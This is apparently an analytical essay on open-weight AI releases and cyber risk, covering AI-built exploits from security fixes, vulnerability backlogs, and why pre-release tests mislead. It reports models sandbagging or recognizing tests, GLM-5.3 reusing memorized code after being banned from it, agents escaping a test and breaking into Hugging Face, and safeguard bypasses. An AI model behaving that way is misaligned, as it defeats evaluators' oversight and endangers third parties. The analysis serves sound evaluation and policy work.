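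Keeping source code private didn't stop Mythos Preview from turning security fixes into exploits. Xiao and colleagues gave it 21 fixes for the core of Windows, without the source code. It produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Microsoft had rated exploitation of one of the eight flaws "unlikely", so companies that use those ratings to decide what to install first could have delayed that fix.

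In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a similar test on the whole browser, using an open model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. If a Firefox user visited a web page the model had built, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers said the task was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

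Each successful attack took about $1,000 of computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of the setup costs, but one with a working setup could attack the next version for about $1,000.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on those too. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also say they make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between offense and defense. Their experiment could not have measured that balance, because nobody in it used GLM-5.3 to protect Firefox.

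The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a fix with an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. This did help defenders, because it should make later attacks of the same kind harder.

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Suppose fixes become public at random times during the week and each goes out with the next release. An attacker who needs 48 hours to develop an exploit would have it ready before the release for five fixes in seven, and one who needs 12 hours would have it ready for 13 in 14. Weekly releases therefore shorten the period of danger but don't remove it. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is harder for projects that write their code in public. Xiao and colleagues also propose reducing the number of flaws, for instance by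 rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

### What happens to the flaws that AI finds

Mozilla, which has the best defensive results so far, fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found. It argued that such models take away an old advantage of attackers, who could spend months of costly human effort looking for a single flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

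Large companies are also fixing more flaws. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expects the number of patches it releases to keep growing for some time. More patches mean fewer flaws, but customers have to install each one, and attackers can study each one to locate the flaw it fixes.

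Smaller projects have had more trouble. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the May figures, so readers can see how they have changed.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
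| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share patched doubled. Many of the reports were still recent in November, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of those flaws after more than five months. The true share could be higher only if many of the early reports turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. Five months is well within the range of estimates for the open-weight lag.

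On the dashboard, "patched" means that the maintainer has released a fix, though Anthropic notes that users may not have installed it. The dashboard also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which uses Anthropic's ledger, a separate list that tracks individual findings. On November 2 the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September.

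The dashboard and the ledger give very different counts of fixed flaws. In September, Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 flaws patched and the ledger showed 202 fixed. By November the dashboard showed 629 and the ledger 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German technology site, concludes that VulnCheck made the record look worse by using the ledger. The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed, since it counts every released patch that Anthropic knows of. But 629 is still a small share of 5,087.

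Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 findings, as VulnCheck does, is also misleading, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Most of those findings are unchecked candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real. Anthropic says this human checking is what limits the pace.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2 percent includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and maintainers had rated,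 Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

Some of the 4,458 unpatched reports are false alarms, so the backlog overstates the danger, but someone still has to read each false report to find out that it is false. In October, the curl project was receiving so many reports that it began accepting those of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

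Better checking seems to help. KIberblick runs a small project that has reported 120 flaws after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Checking tens of thousands of findings this way would take far more people than Anthropic has found so far. Maintainers may also get less time, because Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

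### A steady share of a doubled total

Anthropic's models account for a tiny part of the software flaws that people are now finding. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the company was seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

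A steady share sounds reassuring, but it is a share of a much larger number:

- 2025: 1.4% of 48,150 = about 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, up to November 13: 1.4% of 100,222 = about 1,400 exploited flaws

The share of flaws that are exploited would have had to fall to about 0.7 percent for the number of exploited flaws to stay the same. A security team therefore has about twice as many urgent fixes to install, and twice as many flaws to sort through to find the urgent ones. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams can't identify urgent flaws from severity scores alone, and also need to know which flaws attackers are using and which of their own systems are exposed.

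This calculation depends on accurate counts of published and exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, deliberately doesn't divide one count by the other. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organizations can now register them, a change that didn't affect the lists of exploited flaws. Those lists also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may still exploit recently published flaws.

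The number of exploited flaws could double without harm doubling, because a flaw used once against one company counts the same as one used against thousands. Some of the newly published flaws would have existed anyway, unknown to defenders and exploitable by anyone who found them.

Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that, according to VulnCheck, attackers had exploited about 1 percent of them. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, while a rate of 1.4 percent would have meant about six. These numbers are small, but they fit a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

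### Machines that fixes do not reach

Attackers usually exploit software flaws faster than organizations patch them. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the ratings company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

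Some machines take much longer to update. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of factory control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices. Their owners may have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer, or may be under contract to keep them running without a break.

A machine is exposed to a known flaw for

days exposed = days until the fix is installed − days until an exploit exists

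or for no time at all if the fix comes first. Suppose an exploit takes 30 days to write. Someone who installs the fix after 19 days is never exposed, and a clinic that takes 90 days is exposed for 60. If a model cuts the 30 days to one, the exposure becomes 18 days for the first and 89 for the clinic. Faster exploits therefore take away the protection that people used to get by updating promptly, and make a bad situation somewhat worse for those who don't.

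Owners of rarely updated machines may lose more from the fall in the cost of exploits. When each exploit took weeks of an expert's time, attackers had little reason to develop one for a device that few people own. At $2,000 or less per exploit, many more of these devices become worth attacking. This is an inference from the results on Windows and Firefox, since neither Anthropic's study nor Epoch AI's tested such devices.

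Attackers can quickly exploit newly published flaws in specialized software such as OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On November 8, 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR and set up decoy copies in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. None of the flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so the list would not have warned clinics that relied on it. VulnCheck deliberately left the decoys vulnerable, so they show how fast attackers tried to exploit the flaws, but not how many real clinics they got into. Baines doesn't say whether the attackers used AI.

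A longer head start for defenders does not help a machine that never receives fixes unless the owner uses the time to disconnect it, replace it or protect it some other way.

### What a developer could measure before release

A developer can learn two of these things about its own model while the weights are still private. It can run the tests that others have run on closed models to estimate how long ago a closed model reached the same ability, and so how long defenders have had to prepare. It should also check who had access to that closed model, since a few months of access helps defenders less if only selected partners had it.

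The developer can also repeat the patch-gap experiment by giving its model recent fixes for several kinds of software and recording how many of the fixed flaws it can exploit, how fast and at what cost. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 about two months after its release, but Z.ai could have run a similar test beforehand. The developer can then compare how long its model takes to exploit a flaw with how long fixes take to arrive. Mozilla's public code and release dates show that delay for Firefox, and Microsoft's published schedules give a rough idea for Windows. Nobody has comparable figures for most hospitals and factories, so the comparison is easiest for software whose users are best protected.

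To estimate marginal risk, the developer would have to run the same experiment on the best existing open model. If GLM-5.3 can already exploit a Firefox fix in 12 hours for $1,000, another model that does it in 11 hours adds little risk, while one that succeeds against Chrome adds a lot.

Counts of fixes measure how maintainers coped with reports from earlier models. They are public before a release and give some idea of how much more work maintainers could take on, but they can't predict how many defenders will use the new model or how good its patches will be. A developer that follows the readiness view could set a target for the backlog of unpatched flaws and release the weights once maintainers had reduced the backlog to that level. The backlog would have to include only confirmed flaws, because otherwise anyone could delay a release by sending maintainers more unchecked reports.

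The share of flaws that attackers exploit is the least useful of these figures before a release, because it is known only after the attacks and combines the effects of every model and tool that attackers and defenders use.

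## Why tests before release can mislead

A developer can run many of these tests before publishing a model's weights, but the results can make the model look either weaker than it will be in an attacker's hands or more dangerous than it is. For an open release, underestimating the danger is the more serious error. Zhang asks how anyone can know when a release is too risky if evaluations are better at flagging risks than at confirming safety.

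### Too little effort or time

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. They try to draw out its best performance through the wording of the instructions, the tools they provide and the time they allow. This is called elicitation, and when it is weak, the score understates what the model can do.

A model's score can depend on the prompt, as CAISI found on a small scale when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Z.ai had supplied a prompt that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt offered no mathematical help, but scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. In the gpt-oss study, METR pressed OpenAI for better elicitation to avoid underestimating the model.

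Time limits can make a much bigger difference. Z.ai's model card for its newer model, GLM-5.3, gives results on 869 flaws from ExploitGym, which counts only complete exploits. Raising the limit from two hours per flaw to six increased the number of exploits Kimi K3 built from 36 to 70, and the number GLM-5.3 built from 105 to 130.

Kimi K3 probably gained more because it is slow. Z.ai calculated the limits by assuming that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 produces 40. At those speeds, Kimi K3 needs almost six hours of continuous output to produce as much text as GLM-5.3 does in two. In equal time, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits and Kimi K3 built 36. When Kimi K3 had enough time to produce roughly as much text as GLM-5.3, it built 70. An attacker with a private copy doesn't face these time limits and can run a slow model for a week.

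Testers can partly correct for a limited test budget by reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model can do more than the test shows.

### Models that recognize a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of current safety tests and of ordinary use to measure how reliably models recognize a test and how recognizable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

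A model that refuses more harmful requests in tests than in ordinary use looks safer than it is. This matters less for an open release, because users can remove the refusals anyway. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, is a bigger concern because a developer might then release a model without knowing everything it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Those experiments don't show how often it distorts real tests before a release.

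Measuring a model's awareness of being tested takes more than counting how often it mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results barely agreed. For example, a model's internal activity may indicate that it is in a test even when its answers do not. The paper recommends rewriting test tasks to look like ordinary use.

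A developer has some advantages here because it can change the model as well as question it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work in which researchers reduced test-aware behavior by altering a model's internal activity. Malicious fine-tuning may also help, since it rewards the model for performing as well as it can on the dangerous task.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Even a perfect test on the day of release measures the model only as it is that day. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the Italian company noze. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai states that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the training done after pretraining.

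| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Confirming a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Share of flags, including partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Complete exploits, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Complete exploits, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

Some of the 30-point rise on ExploitBench may come from a difference in setup. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, but the scores it reported for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those AISI and CAISI published in July, so it probably took them from there. The setup is unlikely to explain most of the rise, since changing tools made only a modest difference to GPT-5.5 on the same test.

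An ordinary test of GLM-5.2 could have shown where improvement was likely. The model could already trigger most of the flaws in CyberGym, so it had little room to improve there and much more at the later stages, where most of the gains came. But the test could not have shown how soon the gains would come or how large they would be. Even Z.ai, which knew its own training plans, wrote that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not intended to double its ExploitBench score.

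The choice of test can also mislead. A developer that followed only CyberGym would have seen a seven-point rise and might have concluded that little had changed.

Malicious fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 would have been a better guide. Because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, someone with the GLM-5.2 weights and enough skill, data and computing power could probably have trained them to about GLM-5.3's level. But the test would have had to imitate a very capable adversary. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on so many simulated tasks that its developers needed AI agents to build some of them. OpenAI saw almost no improvement when it trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges. A similar effort with GLM-5.2 might also have produced little improvement, and Z.ai could have mistaken that for a limit of the model.

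The result of a worst-case test depends on how much training the testers assume an attacker can do. The tests of GLM-5.2 were a fair guide to what the June release offered someone who can only download a model and run it, but they probably seriously underestimated what it offered a government with its own AI researchers.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, recommend testing a model again after any material change to its training data, post-training, tools or method of release. A developer can do this for its own next version, but not for versions that other people make from the published weights. Those people don't have to test their versions or tell anyone about them.

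### Leaked answers and easy targets

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. One is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data, so the model can score well from memory.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a possible example of contamination. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, they scored 42 and 78 percent, so the gap grew from 6 points to 36. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could the different work the two tests involve and the tendency of strong models to score close together near the top of an easy test.

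Tests based on published software flaws can overstate a new model's ability because its training data may include the public fixes and any published exploits. This becomes more likely the longer a test is in use. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check the questions.

A model can also look up answers during the test. When Z.ai ran CyberGym, it deleted the record of past changes to each program and blocked most websites to prevent this. Without these steps, a test may measure how well the model looks things up.

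Simulated targets tend to make scores too high as well, because most of them, like AISI's network, have no defenders. The size of this error is uncertain, because real defenses also fail. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face.

Testers can also mistake success at part of a task for success at the whole task. GLM-5.3's 54 percent, like Kimi K3's share of ExploitBench flags, doesn't measure how many exploits the model completed, so its ExploitGym results are more informative about finished attacks.

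The same mistake is possible with plans for physical attacks. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. An attacker with a viable plan still has to get the materials, prepare the attack and avoid the police. Knowing that a model can write the plan is useful, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

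### Substitutes, baselines and old results

The harmless tasks that stand in for real attacks may be harder or easier than the attacks themselves. A test on a heavily protected browser can make a model look weaker than it is, and a trial in a fully equipped laboratory can make it look more helpful than it is.

Standard tests can also miss changes in behavior after someone modifies an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable models.

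Changes in the baseline can make marginal risk look too high or too low. Suppose a developer was preparing to release an open model in July 2026 that scored 50 percent on ExploitBench. The best open model at the time scored 32 percent, so the new one would have seemed to add a lot of risk. Once GLM-5.3 was available, the same score would have seemed to add very little. If the developer had relied on the July comparison but published the model in September, it would have overstated the marginal risk. It could also understate the risk by counting a rival's model that was announced but never published.

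Results can also go out of date soon after they appear. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 37 days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers research from before December 2025. It states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of these tasks was tripling every year, it would have grown by another fifth in the two months before publication.

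Old capability results usually understate what current models can do. Forecasts can too. Most experts expected a model to match the top virology team only after 2030, though one had already done so. But old results can also overstate the danger if defenders have since fixed the flaws that a test used or tightened controls on materials.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to compare fears about a model with what happened after its release. OpenAI worried that people would use the text generator to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

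Between these releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers, and it announced the results in November. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version. OpenAI's detection tool recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

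The lack of visible harm from GPT-2, which people often cite as a false alarm, counts against the original fears but has several possible explanations. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version may have given others time to prepare, or people may have misused it in places OpenAI wasn't monitoring. The delay is the least convincing explanation, since two graduate students published their own model of the same size in August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version.

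OpenAI's staged release provided useful evidence because each version was only somewhat stronger than the last and the company could stop at any point. Staged release is less useful if a new version can do something the earlier ones couldn't do at all, because the weights are already public by the time anyone sees the resulting harm.

### Why reports of harm cannot replace tests

Reports of real misuse avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but they often come too late to make up for unreliable tests before release. Former members of the armed group Boko Haram told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and early 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier. Anyone who searched for public reports in the meantime could have wrongly concluded that the group wasn't using it.

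Reports of AI misuse are also incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and a company may prefer not to publicize a break-in.

Even when investigators know that an attacker used AI, they may not know which model, especially if the attacker ran an open one on a private machine. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered copies that people share publicly. These signs can show what kinds of misuse are happening, but rarely which release made a particular attack possible.

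The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace to its source.

For rare catastrophes, there may be no reports at all. Suppose developers publish 20 powerful open models and none of them leads to a catastrophe. If each release carried the same independent chance p of causing one, then

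chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p)²⁰

If each release independently carries a risk of harm of up to about 14 percent, the chance of twenty safe releases in a row is still above 5 percent. Twenty safe releases would therefore be weak evidence against a risk of one in ten per release, which few people would accept. The risk also rises as models improve, so early releases are even weaker evidence about later ones.

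*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the "Lucretius problem". It argues that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters nobody has thought of, and proposes that they first generate and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically.

Imagined disasters can also mislead. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and rest on speculation about worst cases. It adds that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and easily adapted technology to sophisticated inventions. That history is a good reason to doubt elaborate plots, but it is less reassuring about open models, because the smaller ones are cheap to run and anyone can adapt them.

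The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. With open weights, a government can later repeal a bad rule but can't recall a model that has already been released.

### Nine predictions to check later

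People can judge their decisions more easily later if they write down what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help might happen. Co-author Stephen Casper, interviewed in Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are similar to the thresholds in some AI laws.

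Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that companies and government institutes already worry about most. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

The type of attack (biological, chemical or cyber) would be easy to identify, but the prediction about the model is harder to score. Investigators would have to find out which model the attacker used, and after a disaster people are likely to call any safeguards that failed "poor". For a fair test, someone would have to define poor safeguards before the attack.

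The nine predictions also concern how the first attack happens, so nobody can score them until an attack occurs. If none ever does, they will be no help in judging whether developers were right to publish their models.

A developer could write more useful predictions for its own release by giving each one a probability and a deadline. A common way to score them is

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

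where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe within a year a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If nothing happens, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01, so both look good, although one thinks the danger is ten times as great. It could take decades of such forecasts to tell who judges the risk better.

Predictions about more common events can be checked sooner. A developer could record how likely it thinks it is that, within three months of release, an outside team will use the model to build a complete exploit for a current browser, or that someone will share a copy with its refusals removed. It would then know how accurate its estimates were before deciding about its next model.

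## What the tests of GLM-5.3 predicted and what followed

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August 2026, after months of warnings about letting anyone download a model with such strong hacking skills. Later tests mostly confirmed what the early ones had suggested about its abilities. The evidence about harm is much weaker. A wave of serious software flaws and attacks followed in October, but researchers found the worst of the flaws with a closed model.

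### Warnings from April to August

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected defenders. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and the result "would be chaos". On April 10 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert (2026) later collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as examples of language he had found exaggerated, though he thought Mowshowitz's was more reasonable than the others.

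*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted on April 28 that attackers would probably exploit more public flaws that users hadn't patched over the following months. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicted that criminals would sell access to open models, and to tools for attacking with them, on a black market. Saxe also objected that defenders could not get Mythos, so his complaint was as much about restricting closed models as about publishing open ones.

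Attackers had apparently gained little from AI by then. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the AI-made exploits found in real attacks were not yet very good.

### Two weeks with the weights held back

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source code for the projects' maintainers. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It acknowledged, however, that it could not control what people did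 with the weights.

Z.ai published much more about what GLM-5.3 could do than about how safe it was. The model card gives scores and detailed settings for three cyber tests. It has no results from the two-week safety evaluation: no refusal rates, no test of a copy with the refusals removed, and no account of what the partners found.

The test scores suggested that GLM-5.3 was stronger at confirming known flaws than at exploiting them. It narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at confirming known flaws but captured 54 percent of the ExploitBench flags, against 78 percent for Mythos 5. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that Z.ai admitted the model was weaker at the deeper stages of exploitation.

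Z.ai also reported 2,436 expert-reviewed flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names only Chinese collaborators, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech. But some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS, whose American owners would have to write the fixes.

Reports disagree about how serious the flaws were. Axios, describing Z.ai's new disclosure site, wrote that more than 1,000 were considered critical or high. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) counts 1,097 flaws of "medium-to-high" severity, and two other reports also use this broader category. If they are right, the number of critical or high flaws could be far below 1,000. Finders also tend to overrate severity, as maintainers' much lower ratings of Claude's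 findings showed.

Outsiders could check few of the flaws. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, about 2 percent, in its public ledger around the time of the announcement and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. Secrecy is normal while maintainers work on fixes, but it left the main evidence of a benefit to defenders resting almost entirely on Z.ai's own claims.

The two-week hold gave Z.ai time to test its model, but it was also too short for most defenders to prepare. Firefox fixes alone typically took 19 days to reach users. By the formula in Daniel Commey's analysis, if defenders need three months on average to put protection in place, a two-week head start is long enough only about 14 percent of the time, even if no attacker finds a substitute meanwhile.

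Commentators in August disagreed about the size of the threat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had completed none of the 41 ExploitBench exploits in July. But Kimi K3 is a different model, and GLM-5.3 had already scored much higher on the same test.

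### What outside testers found

CAISI, part of the US government, published its assessment on September 17. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The US government competes with China over AI and appeared in August to be considering how to regulate open models.

Anthropic's own assessment followed on September 29. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, or about one in eight, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the gap of six.

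Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on, though that result is evidence only about Claude as a hosted model. The GLM-5.3 bypasses matter most for people who use the model through a hosting company or don't know how to remove its refusals. The results suggest that any hardening Z.ai did during the two-week hold did little to prevent misuse.

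Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it had justified restricting Mythos Preview by arguing that such abilities were dangerous. Z.ai wanted its model to look capable. Both companies gain from a high estimate of GLM-5.3's abilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is.

Results from other testers therefore carry more weight. The security company Irregular ran the released version through 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers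 say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models. Irregular's business is AI security, so it stands to gain from concern about AI attacks, but it also published a reason to doubt some high scores.

That reason came from a different test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Someone who remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't work on a flaw that was always there. That test allowed the model to use remembered code. In another set of tests, the researchers explicitly banned it from reproducing memorized code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

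Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent a model from using memorized code, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memorized code has less bearing on the three completed attacks, where the model had to reach targets in simulated networks.

The early tests were a good guide to what GLM-5.3 could do. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, published an evaluation on October 30 which found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches what Z.ai had said in August. Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox, also in October, showed that the ability extended to a complete, current browser.

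### The October disclosures

In the second half of October, so many serious security flaws and break-ins became public that some experts called the month "Black October". *AISN #84*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes growing fear of a "hackpocalypse" in which attackers using AI disable large parts of the internet.

The most serious case was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. They allowed an attacker to take over the computer behind a site. One had been in the code for 14 years, and people had noticed it in 2024 without thinking it important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that several researchers identified the danger using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. The events then moved quickly:

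- **October 16:** One of the researchers told Dan Lorenc's team that a PHP problem was coming. That night the team found it independently with a frontier model and a one-line instruction.
- **October 17:** Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, according to Amazon.
- **October 21:** PHP's maintainers had planned to release the fix at 14:00 UTC, but the secret got out more than six hours early. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had not yet seen any exploitation.
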